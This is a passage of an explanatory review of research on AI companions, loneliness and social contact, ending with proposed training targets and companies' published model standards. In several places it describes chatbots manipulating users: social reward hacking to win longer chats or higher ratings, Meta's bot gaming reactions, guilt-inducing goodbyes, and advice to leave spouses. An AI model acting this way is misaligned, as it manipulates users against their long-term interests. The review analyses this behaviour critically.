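The two trials that found an effect compared more AI use with less, and the group with less AI use lived more or less normally. The OpenAI and MIT researchers compared one kind of ChatGPT use with another, and Guingrich and Graziano compared one solitary activity with another. This pattern could mean that AI use has a small effect on contact with other people, and that the effect depends little on the chatbot's voice or the topic. It could also mean that the first two results are partly due to participants' expectations, since participants can more easily guess what researchers hope to find when one group gets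 AI and the other doesn't.

Sample size explains some of the remaining differences. The French trial found changes in life satisfaction and depressed feelings, while the American trial found no change in mood. The French trial had about 20 times as many participants, so its researchers could detect effects that the American researchers would have missed. Talking about one's worries every day may also affect mood more than losing a tool for writing emails.

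De Freitas and colleagues found that people feel less lonely straight after a chat. These trials don't contradict that finding, because the relief did not build up even over a week.

### What a test of engagement tuning would need

French participants chose their own AI tool, and Zhao and colleagues blocked nearly all AI tools. Guingrich and Graziano used Replika without modifying it. OpenAI and MIT came closer to testing the effect of tuning by giving some people a more engaging voice, but a voice is only one part of a product, and they did not train the model behind it towards a different goal. Kirk and colleagues varied a model's warmth and found no measurable effect on social health.

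A direct test would need three groups: one using a model trained to maximise engagement, one using the same model trained for another goal, and one using neither. If both AI groups spent less time with other people than the third group did, and by the same amount, the cause would be AI use itself. If only the first group spent less time, the cause would be the tuning for engagement.

Such a trial would have to be large. If AI use lowers contact by 0.10 SD and tuning accounts for half of that, the two groups with AI would differ by 0.05 SD. The researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

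Experiments that test for crowding out would also have to let people use the models as much as they liked. Kirk and colleagues set sessions of 5 to 10 minutes, which is sensible for comparing how two models feel to talk to. But a product tuned for engagement may displace time with other people mainly because its users stay for an hour when they meant to stay for ten minutes, and that effect can't appear in a trial where everyone has to stop after ten.

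## What happens to regular users over months, and who is most affected?

People who keep using AI companions for months tend to spend less time with others in person and to report lower well-being. This is partly because lonely people seek out AI companions. Two year-long studies from 2026 suggest that using companions may also make people lonelier, but neither establishes this. Some researchers warn that companions help people who already have friends and trap those who don't. There is little evidence for this, and one large survey partly suggests the opposite.

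The randomised trials asked people to change their AI use for no more than a month. To study a year of use, researchers have to follow people who chose it themselves, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, where people chat with AI playing fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. All had used the app for over a month before the first survey, and half for over a year, so the study can't show how their lives changed when they started.

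The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to confide in them. The intensity score combines minutes per day with responses to statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available", so it reflects attachment as well as time. At the first survey, the average user chatted for about half an hour a day.

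Heavy use tended to last and to become more personal. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use at the start had about twice the odds of still using chatbots a year later. They also confided in chatbots more and used them more for companionship. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the share who described their chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 52% to 66%.

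At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The well-being score covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

### How much does lost company explain?

Zhang and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't. Here the third thing is time with other people:

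1. People whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others.
2. People who spent 1 SD more time with others had well-being about 0.14 SD higher.
3. Multiplying the two gives the part that runs through lost company, −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02 SD.
4. The remaining link between chatbot use and well-being was −0.06 SD.

The paper concludes that lower in-person interaction mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being. But by these figures, lower interaction explains less than a third of the link, 0.02 out of 0.08. The conclusion relies on the remaining −0.06 not being statistically significant. The −0.06 could therefore be due to chance, but that doesn't show it is zero, and it is still the larger of the two estimates.

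Both parts are also small. Two people who differed by one standard deviation in how intensively they used chatbots would be expected to differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in well-being.

### Which came first?

The second survey measured chatbot use and time with others at the same moment, and the first didn't measure time with others at all. So we don't know whether heavy users had started spending less time with people or had always spent less.

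A man who became depressed, or whose closest friends moved away, might see fewer people, feel worse and chat with a chatbot every night. His survey answers would look the same as those of someone whose chatbot habit had driven his friends away.

People may also see less of one another for reasons that affect everybody. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer describes an analysis of audio recordings from over 2,000 people. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year, or 28% in total. The decline predates ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused it, but it may have left more people wanting someone to talk to.

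Comparing use in the first survey with well-being in the second is a better test of which affects the other. Zhang and colleagues found that heavy use in the first survey did not significantly predict low well-being in the second once they accounted for earlier well-being and later use. They also estimated people's use between the surveys as a weighted average of their two answers. The link with low well-being weakened as they gave more weight to the first answer. We would expect this if feeling low leads people to chat more, but also if chatting does harm that soon wears off.

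Dropouts add to the uncertainty. Nearly 63% of the original participants didn't return for the second survey, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website that recruited them. Heavy users and people with high well-being were especially likely to drop out, so the second survey may have lost many contented heavy users. The researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted for it, but this corrects only for differences they had recorded.

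The study also can't show whether engagement tuning was responsible. Everyone used the same platform, and the researchers didn't know how the company changed its models during the year.

Three surveys would make the mediation analysis much more informative, because researchers could check whether chatbot use rises before time with others falls, and whether that fall comes before a drop in well-being.

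### Four surveys in twelve months

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed a broader group. It included 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, with an average age of 40 (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Participants could answer four surveys, four months apart, and 979 completed all of them.

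Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially, which included regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader measure of social connection.

| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
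|---|---|---|
| Did feeling lonely or disconnected predict more chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict feeling lonelier or less connected later? | Yes | No significant link |

Lonely people therefore seem to turn to chatbots however loneliness is measured, but whether chatbots then make them lonelier depends on the measure. Dunn argues that social connection is close to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly change, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

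### A loop or simple selection?

There are two simple explanations for why lonely people use chatbots more. One is selection, in which loneliness leads people to chatbots but chatbots don't affect loneliness. The other is a loop, in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier from using them.

Here is an example with invented numbers. After a hard winter, a woman's loneliness is 10 points above her usual level. Apart from any effect of chatting, 40% of any extra loneliness remains after four months. For every 10 extra points, she chats 2 more hours a week by the next survey. If chatting also increases loneliness, each of those weekly hours adds 1 point four months later.

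| | Start | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loneliness, simple selection | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Extra loneliness, loop | 10 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Extra weekly hours, simple selection | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Extra weekly hours, loop | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In both simple selection and the loop, loneliness comes first and heavier use follows, but in the loop, chatting then makes people lonelier. If two people are equally lonely at four months, and one chats for 2 hours a week while the other doesn't chat at all, simple selection implies they will still be equally lonely at eight months, while the loop implies the one who chats will be 2 points lonelier.

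A loop doesn't have to be a downward spiral. The woman recovers in both versions, but more slowly in the loop. With these numbers, her loneliness would keep growing only if each weekly hour added more than 3 points. Folk and Dunn's participants as a group did not steadily increase their chatbot use over the year, which is evidence against a widespread spiral.

Their result for emotional isolation fits a loop, while the one for social connection fits simple selection. But an imprecise measure can make selection look like a loop. A single survey question may miss part of how lonely someone feels in spring, and her heavy chatbot use may reflect the part it missed. Her use would then predict how lonely she says she is in summer, even if it had no effect on her. Asking several questions about recent isolation in every survey would capture more of her loneliness, which would help distinguish this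 explanation from Dunn's.

Something else could also cause both isolation and chatbot use. A woman whose marriage is slowly failing may start confiding in ChatGPT months before she would call herself isolated. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving house, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent, and none predicted more chatbot use. That makes sudden upheavals a less likely explanation, but a marriage can deteriorate for years without an event to report.

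The randomised trials make a loop more plausible than these surveys do alone. But most participants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* had used AI mainly for work, so the fact that they were less lonely without it doesn't show that AI companionship had made them lonelier.

### Do companions help the connected and trap the isolated?

In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University and two colleagues argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that AI companions could deepen social inequality. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises their "rich-get-richer" account. In that account, people with strong ties use a companion to rehearse a hard conversation or to cope until a friend is free, while isolated people use it in place of friends, get less practice with people and gradually lose social skills. The paper proposes a framework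 based on existing research and reports no new data.

SmarterArticles points out a precedent for this idea. In 1998, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut, who later worked on the Character.AI studies, found small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users. By 2002, most of those effects had faded in the same households. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little.

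Experimental evidence suggests that companions can help people who already have relationships. Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with AI, while the others talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Only people who have someone to talk to can benefit in this way.

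The claim about isolated people is harder to support. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* by asking 1,131 Character.AI users how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Users with fewer such people in their lives were somewhat more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. Those who named companionship scored about half a point lower on a 7-point well-being scale than people who used chatbots as intensively but mainly for other reasons.

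In a model that included the number of close ties, the gap was only about 0.2 points. The two models also differed in whether they accounted for intensity, but the smaller gap suggests that companion users were worse off partly because they had fewer close ties to begin with.

If companions trap isolated people, using them should be associated with the lowest well-being among people with few social ties. The table uses the study's estimates to show how many points higher or lower well-being was at different numbers of ties. "Few" and "many" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

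| Close ties | Well-being with 1 SD more intensive use | Well-being when companionship is the main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Few | +0.36 | −0.29 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.22 |
| Many | +0.14 | −0.15 |

In the companionship column, use goes with a slightly larger loss of well-being among people with few ties, as it would in a trap. But the differences between rows could easily be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues found that a model without such differences fitted the data better. Still, only about 130 people named companionship as their main purpose, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference. At one end of the plausible range, companionship use would go with a loss of about half a point of well-being among people with few ties and no loss among people with many.

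The intensity column shows the opposite pattern, and its differences are statistically significant. Heavy use was associated with higher well-being for everyone, especially people with few ties. This fits the view that people with no alternative gain most. Zhang and colleagues note that close ties made less difference to the well-being of heavy users, and suggest instead that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The figures fit both interpretations, because the gap between people with few ties and people with many can narrow if the first group does better or if the second does worse.

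Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, a news article about the research, gives a different impression. It reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks, and that users with few ties felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. The paper's estimates contradict the first statement. Supporting the second would require measuring loneliness before and after people sought support, but the study surveyed them only once.

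The chats that some participants shared are another reason to suspect selection, meaning that people who are already unhappy turn to chatbots. In the most personal chats, 61% of the content concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Someone with that history was probably unhappy long before opening the app.

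Being single also differs from having few social ties. Single people were slightly less likely than others to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, while non-binary people were considerably more likely to. Zhang and colleagues suggest that marginalised people may turn to chatbots when they lack support offline.

### People with nobody else to talk to

Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips. A starving person should eat them if there is nothing else, but chips shouldn't replace better food. On this view, the isolated people who gain most from a companion at first also face the greatest risk later.

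SmarterArticles describes a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Ninety per cent were lonely, and 30 said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Staying alive would matter far more to those 30 students than a small rise in average loneliness. But the survey included only people who had kept using the app, so it would miss anyone who had quit because it didn't help.

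Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that severely lonely Chinese college students were less lonely after one, three and five months of regular conversations with Replika. Loneliness fell more among students who talked to the chatbot than among those who didn't. The Canadian student trial found no such benefit, but few of its participants were very lonely. Companions may help severely lonely people most, but Dunn says that nobody yet knows whether they help this group, who may also be more vulnerable to becoming further isolated.

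*Self-Expansion Through AI* sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. People with closer bonds felt more care and belonging from the relationship, but the groups differed little in general loneliness. Three-quarters of these people named a general-purpose assistant as their companion, so the pattern isn't limited to users of apps like Replika.

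Much of the disagreement may come from treating all isolated people alike. A man who can't leave his flat and whose friends have died meets few people, so a companion has little contact to displace. A shy student in a hall of residence may have just as few close ties but lives among 200 possible friends. A companion could comfort both equally, but only the student risks missing a friendship that was within reach. Studies that count people's existing ties can't distinguish between the two. They would also need to measure how many chances people have to meet others.

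### Young people and older adults

Gallup surveyed people aged 15 to 22, an age when most people still have many such chances. Gault reports that respondents with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, but the quality of online-only friendships had no comparable link to loneliness. Gallup warns that these patterns don't establish whether AI companions add to human relationships or replace them.

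Young people who had none of the kinds of friendship Gallup asked about were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside the family, even after Gallup accounted for country, age, gender and how well they got on with their parents. Taking a companion app away from a teenager in this position wouldn't give them an adult to trust.

Young people's own ratings are a poor guide to what helps. Those who scrolled when they felt lonely rated it about as helpful as others rated meeting someone in person. A teenager may get as much relief from TikTok tonight as from a friend, but still be lonelier next year if she has nobody to see.

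Less is known about older adults. Only 7% of the people in the 2025 Character.AI study were over 50, and nobody who answered the follow-up survey in the year-long study was older than 66. A chatbot did seem to ease older adults' loneliness in the New York pilot mentioned earlier.

How much company an older person has often depends on other people's decisions. A son who phones every Sunday because he worries that his mother is lonely may phone less often once she has a chatbot and sounds content. Trials with older adults should therefore record calls and visits from relatives as well as loneliness.

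## What should assistants be trained to aim for instead?

Developers could probably protect human relationships best by training assistants toward several alignment targets at once. The assistant would avoid inviting attachment and help users act on choices they endorse after reflection. Its developer would also test whether each new version leaves people with more or less human company. Anthropic and OpenAI have published standards that include parts of this plan. OpenAI also reports that ChatGPT has become better at encouraging contact with other people, but its figures describe the chatbot's replies, not how often users see their friends.

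### Socioaffective alignment

Developers usually find out what users prefer and train the assistant to provide it, which treats those preferences as fixed. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that this works badly for relationships, because someone who talks to an assistant every day may come to want different things. They propose "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user change each other.

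"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" warns of "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning up mess might knock over vases to have more to clean. In social reward hacking, the system uses social cues to change what users want or how they see things. It gets longer chats, more personal disclosures or higher ratings while harming users' long-term well-being. Suppose a man complains to a chatbot that his friends are boring and gets a sympathetic reply. He rates it highly, finds his friends a little duller the next time he sees them, and has more to complain about, though neither he nor the company planned this.

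Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts that a user can have with herself. She may want comfort tonight but more confidence next year. She may want advice from an assistant that knows her well but also want her decisions to be her own. And she may value both her companion and her friends, though evenings with the companion leave less time for friends. They link these conflicts to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging with others). An assistant that writes every difficult message for her satisfies her immediate wish but may weaken her ability to write such messages. One remedy is deliberate friction, such as asking her to try a first draft herself.

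The proposal identifies these conflicts but doesn't settle them. It also concentrates on conflicts within one person and leaves conflicts between people mainly to research on AI's wider social effects. For example, a companion could serve Ruth's present and future interests perfectly and still leave Ben alone in the café on Friday evenings because she stays at home with it.

### Five candidate targets

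| Target | What the company measures | How it enters training | What it would protect | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed ratings | Users' opinion of a chat a week or a month later | A reward model learns to predict the later rating | Users who would regret a reply they liked at first | Attached users may still give high ratings |
| Endorsed choices | Whether users stand by their AI use after thinking it over | Written principles, instructions to raters, users' own settings | Users' longer-term plans | The assistant may guess wrongly or influence the answer |
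| Well-being scores | Loneliness, life satisfaction and similar questionnaires | The company compares versions over months and keeps the better one | Users' mental health | Effects are small and hard to trace to particular replies |
| Contact with people | Meetings, calls and time together | The same comparison, or a reward for replies that seem to lead to contact | Time together, for users and their friends | Counts miss the quality of contact |
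| Limits on relationship-seeking | Claimed feelings, guilt about leaving and similar behaviour | Preference training penalises such replies | Users who don't want to become attached | A merely useful assistant can still replace people |

Delayed ratings would help with replies that feel good at the time but turn out badly, such as encouragement to send an angry email. They would help less with attachment. In the UK trial of warm and cold models, users still rated the warm ones higher after a month. A longer delay also wouldn't let Ruth rate the evening with Ben that she missed.

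*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* illustrates endorsed choices with a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. If a woman says in January that she wants to phone her brother more often, an assistant that reminds her in March is following her instructions. Guessing what she would want is riskier. Asking her may not be enough, because after two years with a companion she may sincerely endorse a life she would once have found sad. She might give a better-informed answer after a break. The Americans who left Facebook for four weeks asked for less money to give it up again than they had at first.

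Well-being scores come closer to what matters, but they are noisy. Two weeks without AI lowered average loneliness by only 0.1 SD, while a bereavement or a new job can change one person's score far more. A company couldn't trace someone's bad month to a particular reply, but it could give each of two versions of an assistant to thousands of people and keep the version whose users were better off. Users could still score well while seeing less of other people.

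Contact with other people is the only one of the five targets that directly includes people who don't use the assistant, since every meeting involves somebody else. A company could compare versions of its assistant using survey questions like those in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. But such questions don't distinguish a dull evening with others from a good one, and some people are happier seeing fewer people.

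Limits on relationship-seeking apply to the assistant's behaviour, so the company doesn't need to know anything about its users' lives. The assistant could be friendly but never claim to miss users or make them feel guilty for leaving. In the UK trial, attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, so banning only the most effusive replies would still allow the ones that foster the most attachment.

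Even a strict limit would do little where AI displaces people simply by being useful. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up 77% of use.

### Two replies to a bad week

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he has had a bad week. The assistant could ask another question, which keeps the chat going (reply A), or suggest that he call a friend (reply B). Suppose also that the company knows how users rate each kind of reply out of 10 and how each kind changes the number of times they meet friends each week. It scores each reply by adding the rating to w times the change in weekly meetings, where w is the number of rating points that one meeting a week is worth.

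| | Rating | Change in meetings a week | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 8 | −0.2 | 8 − 0.2w |
| Reply B | 7 | +0.3 | 7 + 0.3w |

B rates 1 point lower than the alternative but has half a meeting more contact per week. It wins only if one meeting a week is worth more than 2 rating points (w > 2).

Training exaggerates the effect of this choice. The next table shows the results of the earlier formula for preference training, again with a penalty strength (β) of 0.1 and an assistant that originally chose A and B equally often.

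| Weight on one meeting a week | Score of A | Score of B | Share of replies that are B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 50% |
| 3 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 99.3% |

If the company raises the weight from 1 to 3, an assistant that nearly always prolonged the chat will nearly always suggest a friend instead, even though users' ratings of the two replies haven't changed. The change is more gradual with a stronger penalty (β = 1), under which the assistant would suggest a friend 62% of the time at a weight of 3.

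The contact figures in this example are probably optimistic. For B to add 0.3 meetings a week, an assistant that suggested seeing a friend twice a week would need about one in seven suggestions to lead to a meeting. If the gap in contact between the replies were 0.05 meetings instead of 0.5, B would score higher only if the weight on contact were above 20. A weight that high isn't absurd, because dinner with a friend can matter far more than a slightly better chat. But a company that chose a modest weight to be cautious would get an assistant that behaves as if contact didn't matter.

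### Who sets the weight?

A company that trains only on ratings has in effect set the weight at 0, and someone would have to choose any other weight.

Users could choose the aim, perhaps on a settings page that asks how much they want the assistant to encourage time with other people. This would respect their wishes, but the same person might ask for a lot of encouragement on a Sunday morning and none on a lonely Tuesday night, and the company would have to decide which answer counts. If the company chose the level itself, it would have a reason to keep it low, since longer chats can bring in more money. Paid raters don't have that incentive, but they can't tell whether the user has a friend to call. Legislators could also limit companies' choices.

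A weight that is right for the user alone can be wrong for the user and his friend together. Suppose one meeting a week is worth 1.5 points to the man with the bad week and the same to his friend.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating | 8 | 7 |
| Value to the user of the change in meetings | −0.3 | +0.45 |
| User's total | 7.7 | 7.45 |
| Value to the friend | −0.3 | +0.45 |
| Total for both | 7.4 | 7.9 |

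Reply A leaves the user 0.25 points better off than reply B would, but it leaves the friend 0.75 points worse off. A company could measure the user's welfare perfectly for the rest of his life and still choose A, which is worse for the two of them overall. Delayed ratings and well-being scores also leave out the effect on the friend, because only the user answers the questions.

Reflection could close part of the gap, but only if the man knows that his friend misses him. He may then prefer B for her sake. The friend might also be exhausted and not want the call, in which case B would make her worse off. A company can't ask every user's friends, but it could run the kind of trial proposed earlier, with pairs of friends.

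### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. By this standard, Claude should not flatter people, or encourage them to use it heavily or rely on it, when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse \[it\] on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

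Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. The aim is mainly for users to make choices they endorse, with some concern for their contact with other people.

They prefer to train judgement instead of fixed rules, and one of their reasons applies to reply B. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. It could then behave that way in other situations. A rule that Claude must always suggest calling a friend would carry the same risk.

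The constitution's protection for friends is weaker. Claude should consider the well-being of people it doesn't work for, but the main example is the other party in a negotiation, who, unlike Ben, is present in the conversation. Companies building on Claude can also give it a persona and change some of its defaults, within Anthropic's policies, so a companion app built on Claude might behave differently from Claude itself.

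OpenAI revised its own standard, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the guidance now rests on five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another value, care, includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. That wording could cover Ben more easily than Anthropic's negotiation example does. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) already aimed to prevent serious harm to "users or others", but few people would count a lost Friday evening as serious.

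The new Spec also rejects immediate approval as a target. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about someone who wants to send an angry email they might later regret. The model can raise that possibility and help them think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI wants to avoid a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit them.

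Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The choice between A and B is difficult because both replies are kind and each has a drawback. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. How much weight the models give to human contact will therefore depend on many small decisions during training, perhaps without anyone at either company having chosen it.

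A published standard is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post about OpenAI's approach, explains that a model's behaviour comes partly from explicit design decisions and partly from how the model generalises them, and that this generalisation can have unintended results.

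### Benchmarks and attempts to steer users towards people

A benchmark of companionship behaviour is a fixed set of messages that researchers send to different models, with a guide for scoring the replies. The UK researchers built one for relationship-seeking and used it to score 100 models on the same 100 prompts. De Freitas and colleagues did something similar when they tested how companion apps respond to goodbyes. Developers can repeat such tests on every new model at little expense, so limits on relationship-seeking are the easiest of the five targets to check.

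In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to steer users towards other people, and it has published some results. Search Engine Journal reports that the new version should notice when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support, and encourage offline contact with people and professional help. OpenAI calls the problem "emotional reliance", which it defines as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life.

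According to the company's own tests and a review by clinicians, the update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. If 100 in every 1,000 test replies had fallen short before, 20 to 35 would now. This is a large improvement in the model's replies, but a user can still read a suggestion to call someone and keep typing. The definition could also miss a contented user who has gradually stopped asking her cousin for advice, because nothing about her looks unhealthy.

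Anthropic also publishes evaluations of how Claude treats vulnerable users, focusing on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. A less sycophantic assistant might help people reconcile after a quarrel, but a sycophancy score doesn't measure whether they reconciled.

Other designs are at an earlier stage. Sony AI's *Studying the Risks and Benefits of AI Companions* mentions companions that encourage users to contact friends or family and others that help older adults keep in touch with loved ones, but gives no results for either. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the Character.AI researchers Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao say they are still trying to identify which features might cause harm. They could then look for remedies, such as limits on use or referrals to human support when a chat suggests someone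 needs it.

The best evidence that an assistant can lead people to talk to one another is still the experiment by Dunn and her colleagues, in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. Those participants already had a particular person and conversation in mind. A general suggestion to call a friend may help much less, because the user must still work out whom to call and what to say. This is a reason to prefer help with a specific step, such as writing an invitation, over general encouragement.

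A trial could compare these approaches by testing three versions of the same assistant. One would make no suggestions, one would suggest contacting other people in general terms, and one would help arrange a particular call or meeting. The researchers would need to count actual meetings and track participants' use of all AI products, because someone who finds ChatGPT preachy might switch to Replika. ChatGPT's records would then show shorter chats even though that person spent just as long talking to AI.

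### Is this paternalistic?

An adult who asks for a chat and gets advice to call a friend has reason to be annoyed. He may already know why he hasn't called. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that people generally see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and they want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

Any assistant influences its user to some extent, and even one trained on ratings steers him towards whatever he approves of in the moment. But that doesn't justify every kind of influence. A suggestion he can ignore is much easier to defend than a limit that ends his chat after an hour. Kirk and colleagues likewise suggest that an assistant could use evidence and sound argument to help someone change his behaviour, if he wants that help.

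Better replies can also reduce the conflict. Suppose reply C listens first and then asks once whether he has told anyone else about his week. If users rate it 7.8 and it adds 0.2 meetings a week, its score is 7.8 + 0.2w. C scores higher than A at any weight above 0.5 and higher than B at any weight below 8, so people who disagree widely about the value of a meeting could still agree on C. A developer might achieve more by looking for replies like this than by arguing over the weight.

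The objection is harder to answer when an adult explicitly asks for a relationship. A benchmark designer has to decide whether a model should lose marks for playing the girlfriend a user requested. Marking it down may protect him from relying on it too much, while marking it up respects his choice. More data on loneliness wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about how far others should protect him from his own decisions. A reasonable compromise would let the model play the part but forbid it to discourage him from leaving or seeing other people.

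### Privacy and gaming

A company would need call records, calendars or locations to directly track users' contact with other people. This data would also reveal details about friends who never agreed to be tracked. Many users would find this worse than an assistant that talks too much, and they would be right to worry about what else the company might do with the data.

But a company doesn't need to monitor every user. It could recruit several thousand volunteers for each new version, ask them the kind of questions that Zhao and colleagues asked, and choose between versions by comparing the group averages. It wouldn't need to connect anyone's social life to a particular conversation. This would be slower than training on individual records, and the company couldn't tailor the assistant to each user's circumstances.

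Comparing whole versions, rather than training directly on reported meetings, would also make the measure harder to game. Training on heart reactions led Meta's chatbot to repeat "Bye!" needlessly. A chatbot trained on reported meetings might suggest seeing a friend to someone who only wanted a recipe. It might also get users to report more meetings than they had by telling them how sociable they have become.

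Companies could game an average too. Suppose 80 of an assistant's 100 users see friends three times a week and the other 20 see nobody. The average is 2.4 times a week. If the assistant irritates the 20 isolated users until they leave, the average rises to 3, although nobody is seeing friends more often. A fair test has to follow everyone who started, including those who quit. The company could also keep one measure, such as friends' reports, out of training and use it only as a check. A version that improved the trained measure but not the reserved one would look suspicious.

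### When the friend or partner is the problem

More contact with other people isn't always better. If a woman's partner controls her money and reads her messages, an assistant trained only to increase meetings between people could encourage her to spend another evening with him. That meeting would count as a success even though it could put her in danger.

An assistant that tries to please her can make the opposite mistake, because it has only her side of the story and training for approval encourages it to agree. Kirk and colleagues mention chatbots that have told people to leave their wives. So an assistant could push one person to stay in an abusive relationship and another to leave a good one after an ordinary quarrel.

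Both mistakes are less likely if the target is contact the user wants, with people she chooses. The assistant could ask whom she feels safe talking to and suggest a sister or an old friend instead of her partner. Researchers could ask participants which meetings they were glad they had. The measure would be more subjective, but a count that includes meetings people dreaded measures friendship poorly.

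### Taking comfort away

Some people would lose a great deal if their assistant became more distant. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's earlier models with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the change had disrupted their relationship with the chatbot. Taipei Times (2025) quotes one user who said the older version got them through very hard times and praised its "warmth and understanding that felt human". *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when their companion's personality changed.

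This grief is a good reason to make changes slowly, announce them in advance and let existing users keep a familiar version for a while. It is also a reason to limit relationship-seeking early, before new users hear a chatbot claim to love them. The more attached people become, the more it hurts when the company changes or closes the product, as most companies eventually do.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests a gentler way to end a relationship with a companion, based on Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected pet died, but some well-kept pets found a partner and moved away instead. A companion could similarly leave for a happy life elsewhere. This story might ease the parting, but it would also imply that the companion had a life of its own and encourage the user to believe it. Limits on relationship-seeking are supposed to prevent that kind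 of claim.

People with nobody to call have the strongest claim to the comfort of an AI companion, and a sensible training target would let them keep it. If a housebound man's friends have all died, neither reply A nor reply B changes how often he meets people. A scores 8 and B scores 7 at every weight, so the assistant should keep him company. A shy student in a hall of residence might send the same message about a bad week, and for him reply B could start a friendship. The assistant can't tell the two apart from that message, so it would have to ask each who else is around.

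## Can laws and product rules protect what one user cannot protect alone?

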